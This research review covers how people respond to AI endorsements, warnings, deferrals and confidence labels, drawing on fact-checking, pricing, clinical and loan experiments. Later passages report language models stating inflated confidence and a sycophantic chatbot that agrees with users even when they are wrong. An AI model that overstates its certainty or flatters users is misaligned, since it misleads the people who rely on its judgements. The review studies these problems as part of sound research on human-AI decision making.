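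In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags. The other saw a small tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. Without tags, people rated 22.0% of false headlines as accurate. In the group that saw tags, this fell to 18.7% for tagged false headlines but rose to 22.9% for untagged ones. The share of true headlines rated accurate, none of which were tagged, rose from 53.0% to 54.2%.

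The effect on untagged headlines is statistically clear, but it is about a third as large as the effect of the tag itself. It is also much smaller than it could have been. A reader who knew that half the false headlines carried a tag should have doubled the odds that each untagged headline was true, which would have raised the 22%, treated loosely as a probability, to 36%. But participants didn't know the proportion, and many may not have noticed the tag. When the researchers asked some of them what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

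Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found no such effect. Their preregistered experiment had 2,994 participants, and all but a control group rated nine headlines. "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not measurably change belief in the others. The experiment ran in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began collecting data, so it is a parallel test and not a failed replication. With about 1,670 people in the groups with tags and 890 in the comparable groups without, it could have missed an effect of one percentage point. The two results are compatible if the implied truth effect of a small tag exists but is tiny.

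Much research on labels can't address what people infer about an unlabelled case. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading images made with AI and found that every label they tried reduced belief in the labelled post. But each person saw only one post, so nobody could compare it with others that had or lacked a label.

### Marking the true headlines as well

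In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues made the labels hard to miss by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture. They asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines. The instructions explained how the stamps worked and stated that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

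| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | FALSE only | FALSE and TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, the implied truth effect on false headlines was 6.4 points, compared with 0.9 in the first experiment. The clearer stamps and the explanation probably contributed to the increase, though participants were also asked about sharing this time instead of accuracy.

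Adding "TRUE" stamps cut the sharing of unlabelled headlines by about 9 points, whether the headlines were true or false. This is the closest available measurement of how endorsing some items affects the items left unendorsed. Part of the drop only cancels the implied truth effect. The rest, about 3 points for false headlines and 6 for true ones, takes sharing below its level in the group without stamps, and only this part counts as contrast.

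The Bayesian model doesn't predict this difference. In the third group, an unlabelled headline was one that nobody had checked, and half of the unlabelled headlines were true, as in the group without stamps. A rational reader should have treated them the same in both groups. Pennycook and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Someone might hesitate to share a headline without a "TRUE" stamp because friends could think less of them for it, but a person pricing an apartment in private wouldn't have that worry. The experiment also had no group that saw only "TRUE" stamps, so it can't show what endorsements do without warnings.

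Participants' answers suggest that explaining what a missing label means doesn't ensure that people understand it. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, an unlabelled headline could have been either verified or unchecked, but 38.3% believed that it had passed a check and only 6.3% wrote that it could be either. In the group that saw both stamps, 16.0% still thought that unlabelled headlines were verified, although the instructions had told them otherwise. If people interpret missing endorsements this differently, some will become more suspicious of unlabelled predictions while others will treat them as before.

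### When an AI declines to judge

In selective prediction, an AI system withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to a person. Designers often estimate the benefits by assuming that the person will decide as they would without the AI. Two experiments tested this assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Seventy per cent of such photographs are empty, and the animals in the others can be distant or camouflaged. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs in the test, leaving the decision to a person, but participants didn't know this. With each photograph they saw the AI's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. Their accuracy was 58.4% with neither and 61.9% with only the deferral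 message.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph. They didn't record how long people took, so this is a guess. People may also have assumed that photographs without a message were easy and looked at them less carefully, since every participant saw all four kinds of screen in a mixed order, including some on which the AI had openly deferred. Some of the 3.5-point difference could then be a loss on unlabelled photographs instead of a gain on labelled ones. Testing a group that never saw any messages would have distinguished these two effects.

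Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that a deferral can itself push people towards an answer. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The AI gave each condition a score. For one group, the system replaced all the wrong scores and a few correct ones with "the model defers to you". Before using the system, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

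On the conditions where the system would defer, clinicians working alone failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed 42% of the time, about as often as those who saw the wrong predictions (41%). But their rate of unnecessary treatment was 41%, close to the 40% for clinicians working alone and well below the 55% for those who saw the wrong predictions. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain part of the increase in missed treatments, but it can't easily explain why unnecessary treatment didn't also increase.

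Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as "no diagnosis", or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. They also explain why the gain Bondi and colleagues found in the photograph task doesn't carry over directly. In that task, the AI had only one prediction to show or withhold. The clinicians saw scores for some of a patient's conditions but not others, so a deferral next to a high score could look like a low score.

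An unendorsed price prediction is less open to this misreading because people can still see it. But they can also over-rely on it, which they couldn't do if it were hidden.

### A message on every loan application

Calibrated coarsening gives every case a label. The designer replaces a detailed AI score with a few broad categories and chooses the boundaries between them to improve people's decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan specialists, 149 of whom completed the experiment. (Dreyfuss also worked on the ChatGPT mathematics experiments.) The specialists decided whether to approve real past applications. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI score, the full score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

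Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% made the right decision 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more often than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

Less information can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose the best policy is to approve any applicant with a score above 50%, but a specialist with doubts about an applicant approves only above 65%. If the specialist sees the full score, they wrongly reject an applicant who scores 55%. If they learn only that the score is above 50%, it could be 55% or 95%, and the chance that it is high may persuade them to approve. Under the theory, the best threshold here is about 50% because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, whereas someone pricing an unusual apartment often does.

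Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found otherwise in a fact-checking experiment, where coarsening the prediction worked no better than showing it in full. Simpler signals may therefore not work better everywhere. The loan categories also summarise what the AI predicts, whereas an endorsement or a warning describes how far to trust the prediction.

Still, the loan experiment suggests a test. Every specialist in the threshold conditions saw a message, whether the score was above or below the line. If the "below" message were replaced with a blank, specialists who knew the rule would lose no information, so any difference in decisions would come from people failing to interpret the blank. Endorsements could be tested the same way. Both groups would read the same explanation beforehand, then one would see "typical" and "unusual" labels and the other would see "typical"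 and a blank.

### From headlines to predictions

The headline experiments make it plausible that people will infer something from a missing endorsement, and that this effect will be weaker than that of a visible label. But headlines come from many sources, so learning that one is true gives a reader little reason to trust the next. Because the predictions on a pricing screen all come from one algorithm, endorsing one can raise a person's opinion of the others. This spill-over would work against the effect of a missing endorsement, so the net effect on predictions could be smaller than the contrast in the headline experiment.

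Another difference from fact-checking makes contrast more likely. Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of the headlines in circulation, so a headline with no label may not have been checked. A computer can easily compare every case with the training data, so a missing endorsement usually means that the case failed the check. Whether people realise this depends on what the designer tells them.

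A person who doubts a price still has to know how to correct it, whereas a reader can act on doubts about a headline just by not sharing it.

### What each policy leaves unlabelled

A designer can have the system label only the cases that pass its check with an endorsement, only the cases that fail with a warning, or both. The table shows the results of each policy for the 100 cases from the first example. The right half of the table assumes that the system checks a random half of the cases.

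| Policy | Unlabelled, all checked | Unusual among them | Algorithm right on unlabelled | Unlabelled, half checked | Unusual among them | Algorithm right on unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse only | 26 | 18 | 62% | 63 | 19 | 78% |
| Warn only | 74 | 2 | 89% | 87 | 11 | 85% |
| Mark every checked case | 0 | 0 | | 50 | 10 | 82% |

If the system checks every case, the choice of policy matters only for people who overlook or misread a blank. If it only endorses, 18 of the 20 unusual cases are left blank, so people have to infer something from a missing label when caution matters most. If it only warns, those 18 cases show a warning and the blanks are mainly on typical cases, where overlooking one does little harm.

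A system that only gives warnings becomes riskier when it misses many unusual cases, because the lack of a warning makes the missed cases seem more credible. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the tags will increase belief in false news on average. Based on the raw percentages for false headlines, the break-even point was 21% in their first experiment and 32% in their second. The exact figure won't carry over to predictions, but a warning system that catches only a small minority of unusual cases could also increase over-reliance on average.

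Labeling every checked case leaves people the least to infer, and using both messages also gave the largest average improvement in the experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues. If the system can't check some cases, a missing label then means only that the case wasn't checked, and the algorithm is as accurate on those cases as it is overall. The designer can remove the remaining doubt by printing "not checked" in the empty space. The clinicians' response to deferrals is a reason to test even that wording before relying on it.

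## When an endorsement lands on the wrong case

Suppose a system checks 20 unusual products and endorses two of them by mistake. People who then trust the algorithm too much on those two are following the endorsement. Spill-over is a different problem, in which endorsements on typical products change how people treat an unusual product that has no endorsement. Rewording the message might prevent spill-over, but preventing false endorsements requires a better check.

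In the sales example, the algorithm's predictions for unusual products are 20 units too low, and people who see no messages add 10, which leaves a deviation of 10. If people add only 2 to the prediction for any endorsed product, a false endorsement raises the deviation to 18. A spill-over of 2 units raises it to 12 for products without an endorsement. Over the 20 products, the two false endorsements add 16 units of deviation, and spill-over on the other 18 adds 36. False endorsements would do more total damage than spill-over if the system endorsed more than four of the 20.

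Researchers who compare only the group averages can mistake false endorsements for a small spill-over. Even if endorsements don't spill over, two false ones lower the mean adjustment on unusual products from 10 to 9.2. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to leave out any unusual case that the system endorsed.

### How a system decides what is typical

The simplest rule, a range check on each feature, can endorse an odd combination that the Mahalanobis distance would catch, as in the earlier example of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two rules differ more when the features are more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, an apartment 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features has a distance of 1.5, while one that is 1.5 above average on bedrooms and 1.5 below on bathrooms has a distance of 6.7. A range check of ±2 standard deviations endorses both. The distances differ so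 much because the sum of the two features has a standard deviation of 1.95 in the training data, while their difference has one of only 0.45. The first apartment's sum of 3 is therefore fairly ordinary, but the second's difference of 3 is extremely rare.

The range check can produce many false endorsements when the relation between features changes. Suppose that in new buildings the number of bathrooms is unrelated to the number of bedrooms, though each number varies as much as before. About 46 of every 100 new apartments would then lie beyond a distance of 2.45, which only about 5% of the training cases exceed. The ±2 rule would catch 8 of those 46 and endorse the other 38.

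With more features, the range check rejects more typical cases and still admits some odd combinations. If there were 20 independent features, only 39% of typical cases would fall within ±2 on all of them. Widening the limits to ±3 would let 95% through, but it would also admit more odd combinations.

The Mahalanobis distance has weaknesses of its own:

- It can dilute an oddity. Two features that together contribute 10 to the squared distance would fail a two-feature check, where the 95% cut-off is 6. With 18 further features that are independent and ordinary, the expected total is about 28, while the cut-off for 20 features is 31.4. The system would probably endorse the case.
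- It treats the training data as a single cloud. If a model learned only from 500-square-foot studios and 3,000-square-foot family apartments, in equal numbers, a 1,750-square-foot apartment would lie exactly at the centre and have a distance of zero. Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases would avoid this mistake.

Neither rule can account for a feature missing from the data, such as a cracked foundation. A stricter cut-off prevents some false endorsements, but it also withholds endorsements from more of the typical cases. Borderline cases, like those in the third experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues, can fall on either side of the cut-off.

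### Why the model's own confidence is a risky guide

A designer could skip the distance calculation and endorse whatever the model is confident about. For a linear price model fitted to *n* apartments, the textbook margin of error on a new prediction is proportional to

√(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/(*n* − 1)),

where *d* is the Mahalanobis distance. With 1,000 training apartments, the margin for the apartment at distance 6.7 is only about 2% wider than for the one at 1.5. The formula assumes that the linear relation holds everywhere, so it allows for uncertainty about the coefficients but not for the possibility that an extra bathroom is worth much less in an odd apartment.

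Neural networks have a similar problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of producing confidence scores on images, text and advertising data, making the inputs progressively less like the training data. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that rescales a model's confidence to fit a sample of typical cases, worked well on typical and slightly shifted images but much less well on heavily shifted ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. Most of the networks trained on handwritten digits were also highly confident about images that weren't digits at all. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks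 generally worked best as the inputs shifted, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Newer image models behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models with three older ones on the ImageNet photograph collection and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on typical photographs, and their calibration often improved under shift, partly because a shift still tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the underconfidence. Recalibrating on typical photographs cut one recent model's average calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. But recalibrating another with temperature scaling increased its error by 1.8 and 3.4 points on the two most severe levels of distortion.

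Correcting a model's underconfidence on typical cases could create false endorsements on unusual ones. Suppose a system endorses any prediction with at least 80% confidence. The model assigns 80% to typical photographs, where it is right 90% of the time, and 70% to unusual ones, where it is right 70% of the time. The system therefore endorses only the predictions on typical photographs. To correct the underconfidence on those, the designer raises every score by 10 points. Predictions on unusual photographs now reach 80%, so the system endorses them too, though the model is still right on only 70% of them.

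These are image classifiers, but price models use tables of features. The closest evidence for tabular models is *Trust Issues* (2020), which concludes that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect unusual cases in medical tabular data.

### Confidence that a language model states

With a language model, the designer can ask for a confidence figure, but how reliable it is depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best-calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident, while several others did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence figures fell between 90% and 100%, so endorsing every answer above 90% would mean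 endorsing nearly all of them. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated and used more of the scale.

The gap between stated confidence and actual success can be much larger on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that survived an audit, the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Including only problems the model rated highly probably widened the gap. The ratings still carried some information, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. But a system that endorsed the model on those 17 problems would have been wrong about 13 of them.

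Added context could also make the same reasoning look more reliable. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model rate its confidence in identical passages of its own reasoning, with and without other context. The ratings were higher on average with the added context.

Better methods than temperature scaling exist, but they may fail on unusual cases for the same reason. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, which their stated confidence hardly reflects. A designer with access to the model's internals could base endorsements on that signal. However, in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), add-on estimators, including ones that read a model's internal state, improved calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but not reliably on other kinds.

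### Learning to correct a confident AI

People might learn to discount an AI that is too confident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to each make 50 judgements about whether an AI had correctly said which colour of moving dot was more common. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They found out immediately after each judgement whether they were right.

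Participants working with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% in the last ten trials. Over the same period, their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. Participants had more trouble in a condition where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Late in the experiment, 44% of participants in that condition were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

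This learning would help much less with false endorsements. The AI in the experiment was equally overconfident throughout, so one correction, such as requiring higher confidence before accepting an answer, worked on every trial. The experiment's settings suggest what would happen if the AI were overconfident only on rare cases. In the standard condition, someone using the best cut-off, 50% confidence, would accept about 2% of the AI's wrong answers. If the AI became as overconfident on an unusual case as it was in the overconfidence condition, someone using the same cut-off would accept half of its wrong answers, so a participant who had learned everything correctly could still be misled.

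They would also have few chances to learn otherwise. If one case in a hundred is misleading, there is about a 60% chance that 50 trials include none. Many workplaces give feedback late or never.

An AI whose confidence is right on average may still not help with the cases people are unsure about. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile after seeing some of the cards and a calibrated AI estimate. The researchers biased which cards people saw, so that in some groups people's confidence fitted badly with the AI's. Those groups benefited less from the AI, most clearly in rounds where first guesses tended to be poor.

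The same thing can happen with endorsements. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the algorithm is right on 89% of the 74 that the system endorses, two of which are unusual. If the two unusual cases and four typical ones look odd to the person deciding, the algorithm is right on only 77% of those six. Someone who relies on the 89% figure will trust the endorsement too much whenever they have a reason to doubt it.

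### Less effort, but also too little trust

In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, they did much better than the AI, getting 62% right. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

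People therefore trusted the AI too little on the same cases that a confidence-based system would endorse. In the second stage, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, without human input, raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. This is a serious objection to the idea that over-trust is the usual error. But it doesn't show how people respond to a false endorsement, because the researchers had calibrated the AI's confidence estimates and told participants so. They note that a designer can recalibrate as the data slowly change, but that requires outcomes from the new kind of case, which aren't available when the first one arrives.

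Their estimates do allow a rough calculation. In one version of their model, a person's final log-odds that a statement is true are 0.8 times the AI's log-odds plus 1.6 times the log-odds from their own information. An ideal reasoner with independent information would give both a weight of 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the AI gives a false statement a 95% chance of being true. An ideal reasoner who believes the AI is calibrated would reject the statement only if their own information put its chance of being true below 5%. The participants would reject it if their own information put that chance below about 19%. With the weights from the earlier radiology experiment, 0.26 and 0.87, the threshold would be about 29%.

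A habit of underweighting the AI lowers accuracy when the AI is right but gives some protection when an endorsement is wrong. Fact-checkers who found moderately strong evidence against the statement would overrule the AI, while an ideal reasoner would not.

Reduced effort matters because people have to find that evidence first. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. When the AI put the chance above 75%, they were also about 11 percentage points less likely to report using outside sources than participants who saw no estimate. Judged on their own information alone, participants' accuracy on these statements fell by an estimated 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. On statements that the AI rated below 25%, it fell by 2.7 points.

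But the AI was right about most of those statements, so skipping a search usually did no harm. On a falsely endorsed case, a search might have turned up a fact that contradicted the AI. The average harm could be tiny even if the harm on those cases was large. An experiment could measure the harm on those cases by endorsing the AI's predictions on a few unusual cases and showing other people the same cases without a message. It would then compare how long the two groups spend on each case and how far they adjust the prediction.

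## Whether warnings restore caution on unusual cases

DiSorbo and colleagues put warnings on individual cases, which cut the average deviation by 35%. A general warning about the whole algorithm is easier to provide. But to offset spill-over, either kind of warning has to make people correct the algorithm more on unusual cases without making them distrust its good predictions.

### Pointing out the odd feature

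Seeing an algorithm's prediction can make people less accurate on an unusual case than they would be without it. In the first two apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, one group worked without a model. This group priced ordinary apartments much less accurately than people who had the model, but priced the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms more accurately, by a little over half a standard deviation in both experiments (a rough conversion from the published test statistics). People who had the model corrected its price for that apartment, but not by enough. The researchers suspect that the prediction acted as an anchor.

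Showing people how the model worked made their over-trust worse. When the apartment had three bathrooms, people who could see that the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't see the formula. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout.

A fourth experiment tested this explanation with 800 new participants. Everyone priced two invented one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms, one of 726 square feet and the other of 350. Half the participants saw the red warning about an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms on both apartments. They went further below the model's price than the others did, by about a third of a standard deviation on each apartment.

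The warning mainly helped people who could see the model's formula. Without the warning, they stayed closer to the model's price than the black-box group did. With the warning, that difference vanished for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one. Calculated from the test statistics, the warning's effect was about half a standard deviation for people who saw the formula, but only 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations for people who saw a black box. Most people who use an algorithm at work never see its formula, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to how much a warning would help them.

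Neither apartment had a real sale price, so nobody can say how many participants corrected too much. The warning also included a request to consider the configuration, from which participants could infer that the researchers expected a different answer.

The experiment provides little evidence about how warnings affect people's use of good predictions, because the warning never appeared on an ordinary apartment. One ordinary apartment, shown without a warning, came between the two odd ones. People should have moved further from the model's price there if the earlier warning had made them suspicious of the model in general, and closer to it if they had learned to treat a missing warning as approval. The published tests cover only the two odd apartments, so they don't distinguish between these possibilities.

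An alternative is to ask people for their own estimates before they see the model's. In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, and those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes about as well as the black-box group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment without the model makes people look at its details. Asking for estimates first requires no way to detect unusual cases, but it takes time on every typical one.

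### Stating that the AI makes mistakes

General warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine that they were clinicians and to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on only ten, all with the same 60/40 mixture of colours. Its errors were therefore systematic, as an algorithm's errors on unusual cases often are. The AI made no errors in the first ten trials, so everyone saw it do well before it made a mistake.

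The first experiment compared three groups, 175 students in total, who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a comparison group that read the same warning but had no AI support.

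The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong. For comparison, it also shows how often they misclassified samples with the opposite mixture, where the majority is just as narrow but the AI was right.

| Experiment | Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
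| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | Warned, with AI | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | Not warned, with AI | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | Warned, without AI | 4% | 13% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the risk of error instead of the accuracy. Their first experiment supports stating the risk over giving no figure, but the evidence that it works better than stating the accuracy is weak. The group told "20% wrong" differed significantly from the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the samples with AI support. No other difference between groups was significant, including the one between the two groups given a figure.

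The students who received no figure also estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often an AI fails doesn't help much when all its failures occur on one kind of case and people don't know which kind.

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points where the AI was wrong and left them unchanged where it was right. In the third experiment, the same warning cut errors on wrong advice by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups were small enough that the difference between the two results could be due to chance. Roughly pooling the results gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 16.

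People in the comparison group, who had no AI, misclassified only 4% of the samples on which it would have misled them. The AI's advice therefore added 28 percentage points of error for warned participants and 31 for the others, so most of the over-reliance remained despite the warning. On the opposite mixture, the AI's advice reduced errors from 13% to 5% for warned participants and to 3% for the others. In this experiment, then, the warning lowered reliance on wrong advice by 3 points and on right advice by 2, and either difference could be due to chance.

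Participants then classified further samples without the AI. On the mixture the AI had misclassified, the error rate was 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who hadn't, and 6% for the comparison group. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to reproduce the AI's mistake later, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the comparison group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

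The task also made it easy for a general warning to work, because participants could check the AI by looking at the cells. A reminder that the AI makes mistakes gave them a reason to look. A buyer can't check a sales forecast for an unusual product that way.

### Telling people to be sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used harder tasks. Its 131 participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and with a simulated AI in another. Alone, they were right roughly two thirds of the time. The AI's accuracy began at 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then returned to 90%.

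Everyone heard that the AI performed well but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition is a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. This instruction hardly affected what people accepted:

| | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |

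The sceptical group accepted wrong advice 1.8 points less often and right advice 0.7 points less often. About 80% of the advice was right, so these changes would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, by the formula used earlier for defendants and biographies. A more detailed analysis, which allowed for how well each person did alone, also found that the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, with no clear benefit on wrong advice.

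Participants' reported trust in the AI fell and their distrust rose as its accuracy declined, though not at the first drop, from 90% to 75%. When the AI recovered, their performance returned to its earlier level but their trust did not. People can apparently distrust an AI more and still use its advice much as before.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with its users. In the study, 2,610 people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with the chatbot. A label stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust and made the chatbot seem less objective, but didn't reliably change how right people felt they were or how willing they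 were to repair the conflict.

If this happened with endorsements, a warning could cancel the rise in trust while people kept making smaller corrections to unusual predictions. A designer who surveyed users would think the problem was solved. But the experiment doesn't compare good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the label made anyone more selective.

Disclosures do sometimes reduce influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot arguing for a policy than one that takes their side in a quarrel. A price prediction doesn't argue for a policy or take anyone's side, so both results are only indirect evidence of how people treat an algorithm's predictions on unusual cases.

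### Stepping in when trust is high

A system could also time its warnings by how much the person trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose simulated patients and had laypeople answer science questions. Each person did 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence and could change their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

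Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Because nobody assigned the trust levels, some of these gaps may reflect differences between doctors. A less skilled doctor, for example, might both trust the AI more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

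Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to each person's latest trust rating, giving reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was high and reasons in favour of its answer when trust was low. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. Inappropriate reliance includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so the 38% doesn't show how much each changed. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition.

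This approach suits spill-over in that it responds to the excess trust that endorsements might create. But high trust isn't a problem on typical cases, and if nine in ten cases are typical, most interventions would come on predictions that people should follow. The system also needs a measure of how much someone trusts it. Participants in the study reported their trust after every problem, and estimates based on their behaviour instead weren't accurate enough. Participants also learned the correct answer every time, so a mistake by the AI could lower their trust. People who read endorsements but never see the outcomes don't get that correction.

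### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning on a typical case. Even a good check produces many of them when unusual cases are rare. Suppose a check flags 90% of unusual products and, by mistake, 10% of typical ones. For every 1,000 products:

| Unusual products | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
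| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In the sales example, the best correction is 20 units on an unusual product and none on a typical one. Someone who adds 15 after every warning misses by 5 when the warning is correct and by 15 when it is a false alarm. If more than half the warnings are false alarms, a person who knows nothing else about the product minimizes their average miss by ignoring every warning. With this check, most warnings are false alarms whenever fewer than one product in ten is unusual. People who stop responding to such warnings may therefore have learned that most of them are wrong.

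A stricter check would give fewer false alarms but miss more unusual products. The designer could also make each warning more informative, for example by stating how far the product lies outside the training data, so that people can adjust the prediction only a little when the product is slightly unusual.

None of these experiments varied how many false alarms a case-by-case warning gave. Vicente and Matute cite older research by Dixon and others on automated aids, in which people used an aid differently depending on whether it mostly missed problems or mostly raised false alarms. In a related test, Vicente and Matute varied whether the AI's wrong advice was to diagnose a healthy patient or to clear a sick one. This made no significant difference, but the errors were in the AI's recommendations, not in warnings.

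General warnings apply to good predictions as well as bad ones, so they give a rough idea of how much harm false alarms do. In the tissue experiments, 50 of the AI's 60 recommendations were right, and the warnings raised errors on the harder of those samples by at most 2 points. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people accepted right advice 0.7 points less often when warned. These effects are small, but a red message on a particular prediction presumably has a stronger one, so a false alarm of that kind could do much more harm.

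### Whether warnings wear off

Habituation means responding less to a message after seeing it many times. The apartment experiment could not measure this because participants saw the red warning only twice.

The tissue experiments provide some evidence on a warning shown once, at the start. In the first, students who received no figure followed the wrong advice more often in the second half of the AI-supported samples than in the first, while the two groups that received a figure stayed roughly constant. In the third, errors rose in both AI-supported groups, including the one that read the warning. Perhaps people forgot the warning within a session of about 13 minutes, in which case repeating it should help. Or perhaps a long run of good recommendations outweighed it. Repetition may then help less, because further good recommendations could offset each reminder, much as a stream of endorsements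 could.

Peters and Scharlau contrast two other experiments on disclaimers for language models. Metzger and colleagues showed a disclaimer before people used the system, and it didn't change their attitudes to the output. Bo and colleagues kept one on the screen throughout, and over-reliance fell. The tasks and measures also differed, so the timing may not explain the different results. People seem more likely to stop reading a permanent disclaimer after a few weeks than other kinds of message, but a single session can't show whether they do.

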